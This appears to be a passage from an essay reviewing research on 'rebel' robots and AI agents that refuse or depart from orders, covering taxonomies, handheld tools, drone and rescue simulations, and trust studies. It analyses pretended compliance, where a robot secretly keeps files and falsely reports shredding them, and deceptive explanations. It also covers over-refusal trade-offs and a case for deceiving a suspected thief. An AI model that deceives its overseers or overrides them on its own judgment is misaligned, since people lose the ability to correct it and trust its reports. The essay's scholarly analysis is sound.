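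Neither version clearly covers a robot that silently does something different from what it was told to do. It makes sense to extend Aha and Coman's version from speech to action. A rebellion would then be implicit if the agent never directly refuses or criticises anything, but what it says or does diverges. Disagreement that never affects the agent's words or actions would fall outside the category.

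### Six ways to resist an order

Suppose an office manager tells a robot to shred a box of old customer files, but the robot has scanned a court letter, unseen by the manager, ordering the company to keep them. The robot could resist in at least six ways. Aha and Coman's 2017 framework covers only some of these, as it mentions verbal communication, non-verbal communication and behaviour as means of expression.

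| Form | What the robot does | In the 2017 framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with reasons | Says that it will not shred the files because of the court order | Yes, as verbal expression |
| Question | Asks whether the court has withdrawn its order | Not as a separate form |
| Counter-proposal | Offers to move the box to the basement instead | Not as a separate form, though Aha and Coman expect rebels to negotiate |
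| Physical resistance | Keeps hold of the box when the manager tries to take it | Yes, as behaviour |
| Silent change of plan | Moves the box to the basement and tells no one | No |
| Pretended compliance | Moves the box to the basement and reports that it has shredded the files | No |

A question is the hardest of these to recognise as rebellion. One test is whether the robot shreds the files once the manager replies, "Just shred them." If it does, it was only asking for information or showing reluctance, but if it still holds on to them, the question was a polite refusal. Asking is often the best choice, since the manager may know something the robot does not, but a robot that keeps asking questions it can already answer is stalling.

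A counter-proposal requires more planning. When Boggs and colleagues' drone objects to spraying herbicide near endangered plants, it works out why the goal is undesirable and how a change could make it acceptable. It then sends the operator its reason and any alternative goals it has found. The operator can pick one or insist on the original goal. No person has yet had to make that choice, because the operators in the experiment were also programs, which chose at random using weighted probabilities.

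Boggs and colleagues also imagine a user in danger who orders a robot to incapacitate an attacker. The robot will not harm a human, but it could adopt the related goal of getting the user to safety. This works because the user gave the order only as a means to safety. A counter-proposal is less likely to satisfy someone who wants exactly what they asked for. If the manager wants the files gone because they incriminate her, moving them to the basement will not satisfy her.

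A silent change of plan can turn into pretended compliance as soon as someone asks about the work. When the manager asks, "Have you finished with those files?", the robot has to reveal what it did, evade the question or lie. It is therefore hard for the robot to stay silent for long if anyone checks its work.

Pretending to comply also requires a better understanding of the order than a silent change does. A robot can take an unexpected route without representing what anybody expected. Arnold and colleagues would call that non-conforming behaviour, not disobedience. To pretend it has obeyed, a robot must represent what obeying would have looked like. A robot that reports success because of a faulty sensor is mistaken rather than pretending.

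The "implicit" category is therefore very mixed. It includes both Cara's honest answer in the line experiment and the robot's false report about the files, because neither directly refuses anything. For anyone deciding which rebellions to allow, whether the interactor can find out about the disagreement matters more than whether the agent says "no".

### A tool that will not drop the tile

Aha and Coman's example of physical resistance is a real robot, described in *The design and evaluation of a cooperative handheld robot* (Gregg-Smith and Mayol-Cuevas, 2015). It is a lightweight tool with a flexible, cable-driven arm, programmed with knowledge of the task. In one of two tests, volunteers used it to pick up coloured tiles and place them in a set pattern. The user carried the tool between the stacks and the board, and the tool placed the tiles precisely.

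Users could choose the order of the tiles but could not depart from the pattern. In a case Mayol-Cuevas (2022) describes in *Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research*, the user reaches for another black tile when the pattern needs no more, and the robot refuses to pick it up and points to the red stack. According to Boggs and colleagues, it also refuses to drop a tile the user is trying to put in the wrong place.

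In the second test, users aimed the tool in space for simulated painting. The researchers compared a tool with no autonomy, a semi-autonomous tool that only gave advice, and a fully autonomous tool that also acted, including by correcting or refusing the user's mistakes. University of Bristol's *Researchers develop intelligent handheld robots* (2015) reports that users tended to prefer the fully autonomous tool. It also reports a significant effect on completion time and a lower perceived workload. Users sometimes remarked on how different it was to work with such a robot. In The Engineer's *Bristol team develop intelligent handheld robots*, Mayol-Cuevas says that they had essentially never shared thinking and action with a handheld tool before.

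These results are encouraging for autonomous tools, but they provide little evidence about refusal. The fully autonomous tool also did the detailed work, which could explain the saved time and lower workload. Measuring the effect of refusal would have required a comparison with a tool that did the same work but let users make their mistakes.

Pointing to the red stack shows the user what to do next, but not why. That is enough for tiles, because the user can see the mistake in the pattern. Mayol-Cuevas also imagines a smart drill that uses floor plans to stop when the user is about to drill through a pipe. The user can't see the pipe behind the wall, and so may think the drill has jammed and push harder. A tool that objects because of something the user can't see needs to explain why in words, or at least with a picture.

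Users also dislike a tool that resists them when they have made no mistake. Stolzenwald and Mayol-Cuevas (2019) recount in *Rebellion and Obedience* that earlier handheld robots sometimes kept pointing at their own choice of next step when the user had picked an equally valid one, which irritated and frustrated people.

Their own experiment produced such conflicts on purpose. Twenty people used a handheld robot to copy patterns of blocks on a television screen, and an eye tracker let the robot predict which block or location each person wanted next. Everyone completed the task in three modes, in random order:

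- *Follow Intention:* the robot moved towards the target that the person seemed to want.
- *Rebel:* it moved towards the target that the person seemed to want least.
- *Random:* it moved towards any available target.

The participants knew only that the robot would move and try to help them. After excluding two people because of faulty eye tracking, Stolzenwald and Mayol-Cuevas found that participants were significantly more frustrated in the Rebel mode than in the Follow Intention mode (*p* = .019). Frustration in the Random mode did not differ significantly from either. The modes had no significant effect on speed or overall workload. Reactions to the Rebel mode varied, and one participant found it easier "because I did not have to think much".

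This is close to an experiment on silent changes of plan, because the robot worked against people's wishes without telling them. However, it had no good reason to do so, and people may have disliked the pointlessness of its choices more than the silence. Adding a mode in which the robot announced and explained each change would help separate the two. The researchers instead used frustration to check the robot's predictions, reasoning that people would get more annoyed if it avoided the target they really wanted.

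### How people respond to a robot's protest

A robot that can speak may be able to change the person's mind. Briggs and Scheutz (2014), in *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, tested whether a humanoid robot could dissuade people from a task by verbally refusing and showing distress. The protest significantly affected what people did.

*Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people respond to a robot's protests mainly because it looks a little like a person. The experiment compared a small humanoid robot with a non-humanoid one, both of which protested verbally against a command. The robot's appearance did not significantly affect how the operators behaved or how much agency they attributed to it. These results were initial, and the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

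The robot's voice could also have been responsible. Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz examined this possibility in *When Robots Object* (2015), whose subtitle refers to evidence for the usefulness of "verbal, but not necessarily spoken protest". If a protest can work without a voice or a human shape, a warehouse vehicle with a small screen could also object effectively. Aha and Coman cite the robot in these experiments, which objected more and more intensely, as an example of an agent reaffirming its objection after a first attempt.

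A protest can work without being justified. The manager can check what the robot says about the court's letter, but a sad voice gives her nothing to check. A robot with a false belief could look just as distressed as one with a true belief, and a robot without feelings gives a false impression whenever it looks distressed. Escalating by adding information would be better. If the manager repeats the order to shred the files, the robot could show her the letter, and if she insists, it could offer to call the company's lawyer.

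### Counternarratives

Orders often come with a story about why they make sense. The manager says the files are ten years old and the company needs the space. The robot could tell a different story, in which the files are evidence and the company will look guilty if they disappear a week after the court's letter. Coman and Aha call the ability to do this counternarrative intelligence. The robot's story can support, express or justify a rebellion.

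For example, the robot might use the story about the evidence to decide whether to resist the order, then tell the story to the manager when refusing, and later to her boss when he asks why the box is still there. To explain itself to either of them, the robot needs some idea of what that person already believes. The manager needs to hear about the letter, while her boss may have read it and want to know why nobody told her. Coman and Aha therefore discuss counternarrative intelligence together with social awareness.

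The same ability would help a robot lie, and Coman and Aha's definition explicitly allows deceptive accounts. A robot that knows the manager worries about repair bills could falsely tell her that the box contains metal clips that would wreck the shredder.

An account of a refusal is sincere if it gives the considerations that actually led to the refusal, whether or not the account is true. If the court withdrew its order this morning and the robot has not heard, the robot's story about the evidence is false but sincere. If the box does contain metal clips, the story about the shredder is true, but still deceptive if the robot would have refused anyway because of the court.

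This suggests a check for symbolic agents, which can record their reasoning. An auditor could compare the robot's explanation with that record. If the record contains the court's letter but nothing about clips, the explanation was insincere. The check works only if the agent cannot edit the record, and it is much harder to apply to a system that does not reason in explicit statements.

### Why a hidden refusal is harder to justify

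Suppose the robot is right about the court order. It could tell the manager that it won't shred the files, or it could quietly move them to the basement and let her believe they are gone. Both choices save the files, but the second misleads the manager.

One difference between quiet deviation and open refusal is that quiet deviation leads other people to act on a false belief. A former customer asks the company whether it still has her records, and the manager, believing the robot destroyed them, says no. The robot was right to keep the files, but it has caused the manager to mislead a customer. If it had refused openly, the manager would have been annoyed but would have known that the company still had the records.

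The robot could also be wrong. Aha and Coman trace most rebellions to differences in information, and the robot may be the one missing information. If the manager has just heard that the court withdrew its order, she can tell the robot so when it refuses openly, but if it hides its refusal, she doesn't get that chance and the mistake may last for years.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability that the robot is right to object. If it objects openly and is wrong, the manager corrects it with probability *c*. If it objects openly and is right, she gets the files shredded anyway with probability *o*. The probability of the wrong outcome is then:

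- with a hidden refusal: 1 − *p*
- with an open refusal: (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) + *po*

Hiding a refusal does better than refusing openly only if *po* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, where *p* is the probability that the robot is right, *o* is the share of sound refusals the manager defeats, and *c* is the share of mistaken refusals she corrects. If she corrects 90% of mistaken refusals and defeats 10% of sound ones, the robot has to be right more than 90% of the time for hiding to do better. If she overrules every refusal, *c* and *o* are both 1, and the robot only has to be right more than half the time. An agent gains nothing by hiding if it has the final say and nobody can work around it, because *o* is then zero.

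The calculation still makes the hidden refusal look better than it is, because it leaves out the misled customer and the loss of trust. A robot that refuses openly has failed to do one task, but if the manager discovers the box in the basement, she has reason to doubt every report the robot has made.

The case for hiding a refusal is strongest when openness would help someone do wrong. For example, a thief might send a hotel robot to fetch a guest's suitcase. If the robot openly refuses, the thief may fetch the suitcase himself. If it says "On my way", takes the suitcase to the reception desk and alerts the staff, the guest keeps her belongings. The arguments against concealment are weak here because the thief has no legitimate plans that depend on the truth, and he would use an honest answer to get around the robot.

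The robot may have misjudged him. If he is the guest's husband, the receptionist can hand over the suitcase and apologise, but only because the robot told the staff what it was doing. The example justifies deceiving a suspected thief only while the robot reports to the people responsible for it. If it deceived its supervisors too, nobody could catch its mistakes.

There is also a milder case for silence, which is to avoid interrupting someone without deceiving them. A drone that reroutes around a hazard without asking, like those of Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, spares a busy operator a decision. It can still record the detour where the operator will see it, and it should tell the operator at once if the detour affects something they may be counting on, such as the arrival time. The operator can also agree to such detours in advance, but then they hardly count as rebellion.

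### Explaining a rebellion afterwards

Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues (2018) argue in *Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents* that any agent able to rebel should also be able to explain itself, because the ability to rebel makes it less predictable. They propose ways to do this but did not build an agent that uses them.

Dannenhauer and colleagues' main example is a drone ordered to deliver a package and return. The direct route crosses a lake, but the drone flies around it because it treats flying over water as dangerous, which its distant operator does not know. They call this a rebellion against the operator's wish for a direct flight, and point out that the drone does not know it is rebelling. The operator never stated this wish, so the drone followed its order and departed only from what the operator expected.

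The operator can question the drone during or after the flight. If the operator asks whether it was pursuing another goal, the drone says it was not. If asked whether its plan was the most efficient, it says this was the most direct route given its preferences. Without the phrase "given its preferences", the operator would conclude that the drone could not have flown straight across. When the operator asks about the water, the drone explains that the water is too dangerous.

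In another version, the operator knows that the drone prefers to avoid water, but a fire blocks the expected route. The drone delivers the package by going the other way round the lake, then runs low on fuel and returns over the water. An operator who cannot see the fire might guess that the drone had picked up a second package on the way. Dannenhauer and colleagues note that people who know an agent can rebel may be quicker to blame rebellion for anything unexpected. Here the drone can explain that fire blocked its outbound route and that, on the way back, the need to get home outweighed its preference.

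The delivery drone changes its goal only when it comes across a serious car crash. It abandons or suspends the delivery and airlifts the driver to hospital, which leaves it with too little fuel to deliver the package. It then has to explain both why it put the driver first and why it did not finish the delivery later, since the operator might accept the rescue and still want to know about the package.

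To answer such questions, an agent needs a record of its decisions that it can trace backwards. In goal-driven autonomy, an agent adopts a new goal because of how it explains a discrepancy. It can trace that explanation back to the discrepancy, such as the failure of the seventh action in the plan, and then to the reason the planner chose that plan. Dannenhauer and colleagues suggest giving this information in layers. If the operator asks why the drone abandoned its goal, the drone first reports that it found a discrepancy it could not resolve. It names the action it could not carry out, and the part of the goal that depended on that action, only if the operator asks for more.

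Rejecting a goal outright is harder to explain. Ideally, the agent would show that every way of achieving the goal violates one of its conditions, but it usually can't prove that no acceptable plan exists. Dannenhauer and colleagues suggest that the agent and its operator search together. A drone's operator might ask, "What if you fly along the northern shore?", and the drone would work out that plan and report where it fails. If the plan works, the drone learns that it didn't need to refuse.

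Long missions make it harder for an agent to explain its decisions. It may carry out thousands of actions and change its goals several times before anyone asks about them. It can store the alternatives it rejected at each step, which takes up memory, or reconstruct them when someone asks, which takes time. A person who faces a hundred puzzling decisions may also decide that the robot is untrustworthy and stop using it without asking for an explanation.

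An operator who never notices a deviation won't ask about it, so Dannenhauer and colleagues suggest that an agent could volunteer an explanation when it predicts that its behaviour will seem strange. This requires a model of what the operator expects. The drone that flew around the lake had no such model, so the simplest fix would be to show the operator the planned route before take-off.

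## The stages of a rebellion, and what running agents gained and lost

An explanation usually comes near the end of a rebellion, which may have begun weeks earlier. Aha and Coman divide the process into four stages. The warehouse robot that works with Ana and Ben can serve as an example.

1. *Pre-rebellion.* The agent observes whatever affects its motivation. The robot records how many boxes each packer handles in an hour and how many mistakes they make.
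2. *Rebellion deliberation.* The agent weighs the factors and decides whether to rebel. When the manager asks about the extra lorry, it works out that the work would be too much for Ben.
3. *Rebellion execution.* Something triggers the rebellion and the agent expresses it. The robot tells the manager that the team can't take the lorry.
4. *Post-rebellion.* The agent responds to the interactor's reaction. If the manager insists, the robot can repeat its objection or give way, and it may have to repair the manager's trust.

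Deliberation has no fixed place in this list. Aha and Coman define it as any episode, before or during the rebellion, in which the agent assesses the factors, so it can also stop a rebellion that has already begun. For example, if a third packer arrives while the robot and the manager are still arguing, the robot can reconsider and accept the lorry. Aha and Coman add that stages may overlap or be missing.

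Pre-rebellion can make the later stages easier. The agent can plan how to phrase a possible refusal, and its behaviour may show that one is coming. If the robot mentions on Monday that Ben is close to his limit, its refusal on Thursday will surprise nobody, and the manager might not book the lorry.

According to Slavkovik and colleagues' summary, the agent in the 2018 version of the framework also weighs inhibiting factors, which count against rebelling. For instance, the lorry might be carrying supplies for a hospital. The 2017 paper includes only motivating and supporting factors, so it has no separate category for such reasons.

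Slavkovik and colleagues adapt the stages to single orders. Their pre-rebellion stage consists only of designing the machine to consider an order before carrying it out. The machine then accepts the order or refuses it with reasons, and if the person overrides the refusal, the machine deliberates again. This model suits a robot taxi that meets each passenger once, but it leaves out the weeks of observation that gave the warehouse robot its reason to object.

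### What triggers a rebellion

Aha and Coman ask which of several rules an agent might use to trigger a rebellion, but they do not choose one. The warehouse robot could apply any of them.

| Rule | When the robot refuses the lorry |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Its score for the team's strain is above 5 |
| Single sufficient event | A packer has reported an injury, whatever else is true |
| Set of conditions | Ben is on shift, the lorry would take him above 40 boxes an hour, and nobody is free to help him |
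| Projection | It predicts that the team would make too many mistakes later in the day |

A designer can combine projection with the other rules, because projection only determines whether the agent looks at the present state or a predicted one. The agent still needs a rule for judging that state. The robot that predicts "too many" mistakes applies a threshold to a projection. The Nao on the desk combined a set of conditions with a projection of what would happen if it moved forward a metre.

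Projection lets an agent object before any harm occurs, but the agent will refuse wrongly if its prediction is wrong. A single triggering event is quick to detect and easy to explain, but the robot would turn the lorry away even for an injury as minor as a paper cut. A set of conditions is more discriminating but misses cases its programmer did not think of, such as a day when Ana is the one struggling.

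A threshold can also move. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai simulate robots that estimate the risk of each order, and one of these robots compares the estimate with a threshold τ that depends on the user:

τ = τ₀ + *c*₁(1 − trust) + *c*₂(1 − valence)

Trust and valence (how positive the user feels) run from 0 to 1, and τ₀ is normally 0.5. Suppose *c*₁ is 0.2 and valence is 1. With full trust, τ is 0.5, and the robot refuses an order with an estimated risk of 0.55. If trust falls to 0.5, τ rises to 0.6, and the robot carries out the same order. Kuzmenko and Shvai write that low trust makes the robot more inclined to refuse, but a robot that refuses orders when the risk is above τ would take more risks for people who trusted it less.

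Slavkovik and colleagues use thresholds earlier in the process, to decide when an order needs checking. Checking every order wastes time, so a machine might run its full checks only when an order interrupts another task, raises a possible conflict with a norm or arrives when the battery is low. They also suggest that a machine could learn when to check by examining a random sample of orders and looking for patterns in the ones it should refuse. That should work for common problems, but a rare hazard may never appear in the sample, and the machine would then learn not to check for it.

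### Drones that object to spraying

The herbicide drones of Boggs and colleagues are programs in a simulated nature reserve, where an operator wants to destroy every invasive plant and the drones try to protect endangered ones. The process runs as follows:

1. The operator orders a drone to spray an invasive plant.
2. If the drone can't reach the goal, it drops it. If it detects no endangered plant within range of the spray, it plans a route and sprays.
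3. If it does detect one, it sends the operator its objection and any alternative goals.
4. The operator accepts the objection or insists on the order. A weighted die decides, and Boggs and colleagues call the probability of insisting the operator's "resolve".
5. If the operator insists, the drone rolls a weighted die of its own and either gives in or persists. It has the final say.
6. Both sides remember the outcome. An operator that accepted the objection does not give that drone the same goal again. A drone that gave in stops objecting to the goal, and one that persisted will reject it automatically in future.

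Boggs and colleagues write that their drone goes through every stage except pre-rebellion, because it only reacts to orders. Aha and Coman would probably count its search for endangered plants before objecting as a brief pre-rebellion. However, the drone doesn't build up a record of its operator or fellow drones.

One drone can also alert another. Suppose drone A is about to spray and hasn't seen an endangered orchid within reach of its spray. Drone B has seen the orchid and messages A, which then objects to the order. Boggs and colleagues call B proactive, and B does start an exchange, though with A rather than the operator. A's own rebellion is still reactive. B gives A a fact but no new motive, since A would have objected on its own if it had seen the orchid. That makes the alert less worrying than emotional contagion, although a mistaken sighting could spread in the same way.

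Boggs and colleagues give each drone a "rebelliousness" between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the drone *gives in* when the operator insists. "Chance of giving in" is a clearer name, since a drone rated 1 always obeys in the end and one rated 0 never does. In their conclusions, however, they use "heightened agent rebelliousness" in the ordinary sense, for drones that persist more.

The simulation used a 10 × 10 grid with five drones and one operator. Plants occupied 10%, 20% or 40% of the squares, with 0.5, 1 or 1.5 endangered plants for every invasive one. Resolve and the chance of giving in each took five values from 0 to 1. This gave 3 × 3 × 5 × 5 = 225 settings, each run three times, for a total of 675 missions.

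As the drones' chance of giving in rose from 0 to 1, the share of invasive plants destroyed rose by about 20 percentage points and the share of endangered plants surviving fell by about as much. Raising the operator's resolve from 0 to 1 moved both shares in the same directions, but by about 60 points.

Boggs and colleagues suggest that the drone's probability of giving in (*q*) matters less than the operator's probability of insisting (*r*) because it comes into play only after the operator has insisted. This can't be the whole explanation, because the operator's insistence also matters only if the drone then gives in. An objection ends in spraying with probability *rq*, which is about 19% for *r* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.25. Swapping the two values gives the same result, so both sides would have equal influence in a single round.

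Something else in the simulation must favour the operator, possibly its own memory. An operator that accepts an objection stops giving that drone the goal, whereas one that insists and fails can presumably issue the order again, so a resolute operator may get more attempts.

### The search for an ideal rate

Boggs and colleagues expected to find an ideal rate of rebellion for a given way of scoring the mission. They tried three scores. One gave equal weight to destroying invasive plants and saving endangered ones, another gave double weight to destroying invasive plants, and the third gave double weight to saving endangered ones.

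When saving endangered plants counted double, drones that persisted did better. When destroying invasive plants counted double, they did worse, and with equal weights their persistence made no difference. The 20-point shifts almost guarantee this pattern. Suppose the score is a weighted average, and compare drones that never give in with drones that always do:

- equal weights: ½ × 20 − ½ × 20 = 0
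- endangered plants count double: ⅔ × 20 − ⅓ × 20 ≈ +7 points
- invasive plants count double: ⅓ × 20 − ⅔ × 20 ≈ −7 points

On these figures, the best drone either always persists or never does, depending on the mission's purpose. Boggs and colleagues conclude that a rebel would need to estimate both the operator's resolve and how its team will judge the mission.

The rate of rebellion is a strange thing to optimise, though, because it matters which orders the drone resists. Suppose one order would destroy four invasive plants and one endangered plant, and another would destroy one invasive plant and four endangered ones. A drone that persists at random half the time will on average destroy 2.5 invasive plants and save 2.5 endangered ones. A drone that obeys the first order and resists only the second also rebels half the time, but it destroys four invasive plants and saves four endangered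 ones. The simulated drones can't choose between orders this way, because they object whenever any endangered plant is in range and then persist or give in at random.

Some of the conflicts may also be avoidable without any rebellion. Boggs and colleagues treat the loss of an endangered plant as unavoidable when the plant grows close to an invasive one. But under their rules, the spray kills everything within one square of the drone, and the drone sprays from beside its target. If the endangered plant is just east of the invasive one, a drone that sprays from the west will reach only the invasive plant. The discrepancy in that case is with the plan, not the goal, so a better planner could resolve it.

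Mohammad and colleagues rebuilt the reserve on a 6 × 6 grid for their gardening robot, which, unlike the randomly rebelling drones, has a reason to rebel. In 2,000 random scenarios with between 1 and 20 goals each, it achieved a larger share of its goals than a robot that never rebels.

Their score counts every native plant left alive as a goal achieved, which favours a robot that sprays less. In their worked example, the robots must remove two invasive plants and preserve three native ones. The obedient robot removes both invasive plants but kills all the native ones, so it achieves two goals out of five. The rebel removes one invasive plant, kills one native plant by accident and then refuses to spray again, so it achieves three. A robot that never moved would also achieve three. Adding such a robot to the experiment would show how much of the rebel's advantage comes from choosing well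 and how much from doing less.

### Planning around a red zone

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues use no dice in *R-HTN*, and their drones do not ask anyone for permission. The letters stand for "rebellious hierarchical task network". A hierarchical task network planner breaks a large task into smaller ones until only actions are left, using recipes called methods. For the task "reach the brown square", a drone has two methods:

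- If the square is at least two cells away, move one cell towards it, then carry out the task "reach the brown square" again.
- If the square is next to the drone, move onto it.

The drone plans online, meaning it carries out each action as soon as it has planned it and then looks at the world again. This matters because the red zones, which might be patches of bad weather, disappear and reappear elsewhere during the flight.

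*R-HTN* distinguishes two kinds of discrepancy with a built-in directive δ, such as the rule against red zones. In an *immediate* discrepancy, δ(*s*) is true of the present state *s*, as when the drone is already in a red zone. In a *projected* discrepancy, δ is true of the state that the next *n* planned actions would lead to. The taxonomy's third entry, the "adaptive discrepancy", is actually a remedy, a repaired plan that still reaches the goal and whose next *n* actions do not end in a violation.

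Before each action, the program checks whether the present state violates a directive. If it doesn't, the program checks the state one action ahead, so *n* is 1 in practice. If either state violates a directive, a repair procedure changes the task list. For the drones, it replaces the next move with the permitted move that ends closest to the destination, measured by Manhattan distance (the number of columns plus the number of rows between two cells).

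Suppose a drone is in column 8, row 5, counting rows downwards, and its destination is in column 5, row 12. The distance is 3 + 7 = 10. The plan begins with a move down, but a red zone covers columns 8 and 9 in rows 6 and 7.

| Move | New cell | Distance left | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | (8, 6) | 3 + 6 = 9 | No, red zone |
| Left | (7, 5) | 2 + 7 = 9 | Yes |
| Right | (9, 5) | 4 + 7 = 11 | Yes |
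| Up | (8, 4) | 3 + 8 = 11 | Yes |

The repair procedure replaces "down" with "left" and keeps the task of reaching the destination. The way down from column 7 is clear. The drone arrives after ten moves, the same number it would have needed without the red zone, because it had to go left at some point anyway.

The problem becomes much harder for this rule if the destination is straight below the drone, at (8, 12), and the red zone covers columns 7 and 8. The distance is now 7, and moving left, right or up increases it to 8. If the drone goes right, it can fly down past the zone and arrive after nine moves. If it goes left, the zone is still below it, and the permitted move that ends closest to the destination takes it back to where it started. A drone that always broke this tie by going left would move back and forth between two cells until the zone moved or the drone ran out of energy.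 A planner that looked several moves ahead would avoid this. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues propose longer lookahead as future work, though for maps where a drone cannot retrace its steps.

### What the detours achieved

The experiment compared three types of drone. *Compliant* drones ignore the directives, *Nonadaptive* drones stop and wait for a new command when they would otherwise violate a directive, and *Adaptive* drones repair their plans. In each episode, five drones of the same type flew from one cell of a 20 × 20 grid with ten red zones to five different destinations. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues varied the zones' chance of relocating at each time step from 0 to 50%, and ran 100 episodes per setting for each type.

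| Type of drone | Average goals reached, out of 5 | Average violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 |
| Nonadaptive | 2 to 2.5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 4 to 4.5 | 0 |

The Adaptive drones fell short of five because a red zone sometimes covered a destination and some drones ran out of energy while detouring around one. Compliant drones did better when the zones moved often, since a zone in their path might be gone before they reached it.

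The zeros show that the program works as intended, but they are unsurprising. Red zones never appear on top of a drone, every move takes the drone exactly where intended, and the program checks each move first. Under those rules, a drone that always has a permitted move can't commit a violation. Wind would change this, because it might push a drone flying straight up sideways into a red zone. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues think their method could treat any move with a possible bad outcome as a violation. They say that accepting moves with, for example, a 95% chance of staying out of red zones would need further research.

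The difference in goals depends heavily on how much energy it takes to enter a red zone. Each drone starts with 38 energy points, enough for the longest direct flight on the map. An ordinary move uses one point, but a move into, out of or within a red zone uses 20. Entering and leaving a zone therefore takes at least 40 points, more than a drone has. Unless its destination is in the zone or at its very edge, or the zone moves away in time, a Compliant drone that obeys an order to fly into one will run out of energy before it arrives.

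A different feature of the set-up puts the Nonadaptive drones at a disadvantage. They stop so that the user can give them a new command, but the simulated user only picks destinations at random and does not help a stranded drone find another way. A real operator with time to respond might have rescued many of those flights. The comparison still shows that stopping is a poor policy when nobody is available to respond.

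In the team's game, monsters take the place of red zones, and a simulated player sends one character to two gold locations in turn. If the character meets a monster, they fight to the death. The equivalent of coin flips decides the fight, and the character has an even chance of surviving its first one. The Compliant character died in more than half of the episodes. The Adaptive "coward" never died, reached the most goals and collected the most gold. The Nonadaptive character also survived but stopped at the first monster in its way.

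These scores are weak evidence of believability. No players watched the coward, so nobody knows whether its detours looked like fear or like ordinary good route-finding.

### When breaking the rule costs no time

In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested the effect of the extra time it takes to enter a hazard zone. They ran their simulated rescue vehicles on 1,000 random maps, each with five victims and five hazard zones. The user assigned one victim to the vehicle, which had 45 units of time to reach that person. An ordinary move took one unit and a move into a hazard zone took six. The team then repeated the experiment with hazard moves that also took one unit but still counted as norm violations.

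| Vehicle | Assigned rescues completed, hazards slow | Assigned rescues completed, hazards not slow |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient: ignores the norm | 72.6% | 100% |
| Rule-keeping: avoids hazards | 81.3% | 81.1% |

When hazards slowed the vehicles down, the norm-following vehicle also carried out more of its orders than the obedient one. When hazards caused no delay, the obedient vehicle completed every assigned rescue, while the norm-following one still failed in almost a fifth of them, probably because some victims were inside hazard zones. Five zones of 16 cells each cover up to a fifth of the map's 400 cells, so a victim placed at random would be in one nearly that often.

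When hazards are faster, the obedient vehicle is not necessarily better, because it violated the norm, and on a real site the smoke might injure the people it had picked up. But the rebelling vehicle then leaves a person in the smoke. With slow hazards, this drawback mostly doesn't show up in the simulation, because following the norm also saves time.

One advantage remained without the time penalty. Two of the vehicles avoid hazards and also stop for other victims on the way, but only one, called "dutiful" in the paper, first checks that it can still rescue the assigned person. The dutiful vehicle completed 81.1% of its assigned rescues, compared with 50.7% for the other, and saved more people in total, an average of 1.54 per mission against 1.36. This is better evidence for a particular kind of rebel than the drone experiments provide, since the gain doesn't depend on how heavily hazards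 are penalized. However, the dutiful vehicle is also limited to one detour for other victims per mission, while the other vehicle is not.

### Rules and people that the programmers made up

In all these simulations, a programmer decided what the agent should object to, so its objections were correct by definition. Every red zone in *R-HTN* is a real hazard, and the drone always knows where the zones are. The experiment therefore can't show how often a drone would abandon a sound order because of a faulty sensor or an outdated map. Adding some false red zones to the drones' maps would be an easy way to start measuring this. A programmer also chose the numbers in the rescue simulation. One version of the vehicle gains 50 points for picking up a victim and loses one for each unit of time, so it will accept nearly any short detour. Different numbers would have changed which detours it accepts.

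The simulated operator is a poor substitute for a person because it responds at random, whatever reasons the drone gives. With a resolve of 0.75, it rejects an excellent objection as often as a silly one. The 675 missions therefore can't show whether good reasons persuade people, or whether people learn to distinguish a drone that objects with good reason from one that objects too readily. A human operator's resolve would also change during the mission, and a person might give up on a puzzling robot, as Dannenhauer and colleagues warn.

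*When Robots Say No* uses simulated users whose trust rises and falls, built from real people's ratings. Kuzmenko and Shvai asked 54 people, mostly aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine, to read ten short scenarios in which someone gives a robot a risky order. On a scale from 1 to 7, the readers' trust averaged 2.84 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused with an expression of concern, and 6.20 when it refused and proposed something safer.

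They then compared ways of deciding when to refuse. A robot that always complied caused harm on 70.2% of the risky orders it received. One that refused orders above a fixed threshold of estimated risk caused harm on 25.8%, and varying the threshold with the user's trust and mood did not lower that figure. A robot trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, caused harm on 0.5%.

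The trade-off was that the trained robot refused more often, 19.2 times per episode compared with 10.6 for the fixed threshold. A smaller share of its refusals were justified, 78% compared with 91%. Yet the simulated users trusted it far more, with an average of 0.98 out of 1 compared with 0.26.

The simulation was almost bound to find that people prefer a robot that never hurts anyone, even if it occasionally refuses a harmless request. People might really prefer such a robot, but all ten scenarios involved a risky order, so none of the 54 readers rated a needless refusal. The formula for trust also rewards an explained refusal whether or not the order was dangerous. When Kuzmenko and Shvai tested robots trained in the same way on unfamiliar types of simulated user and under harsher conditions, harm rose to 9.9% and trust fell to 0.46. They describe their measures of trust and blame as proxies,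 and plan trials with videos and real robots.

A test of the drones with people would be fairly easy to design, because *R-HTN* adapts its map from a simulator that researchers built to study human operators. Giving Adaptive drones to busy operators would show whether the detours reduce their workload, and whether the operators lose track of aircraft that no longer fly where they expect.

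## How well the categories sort actual cases

Aha and Coman only partly classify their seven Cara scenarios. Classifying every scenario on three dimensions (expression, focus and initiation) takes 21 decisions, and they make nine. They classify scenarios 1 and 3 on all three dimensions, scenario 7 as outward-oriented and proactive, and scenario 5 only as proactive. They don't classify the other three scenarios.

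Some of the gaps are easy to fill. In scenario 2, Cara argues openly with the director about how she should deliver her own lines, so her rebellion is explicit and inward-oriented. It is also reactive if the director has just given her an instruction. The employee in scenario 4 belongs in the same categories, because she openly says she would rather not take the position her company has offered.

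Scenario 5 is harder to classify. Cara refuses to keep working unless her supervisor postpones the release. She withholds her own work, which suggests inward-oriented rebellion, but she does so to change her supervisor's decision, as strikers do. "Outward-oriented" seems the better label, since she doesn't object to the work itself and will presumably resume it once the release is postponed.

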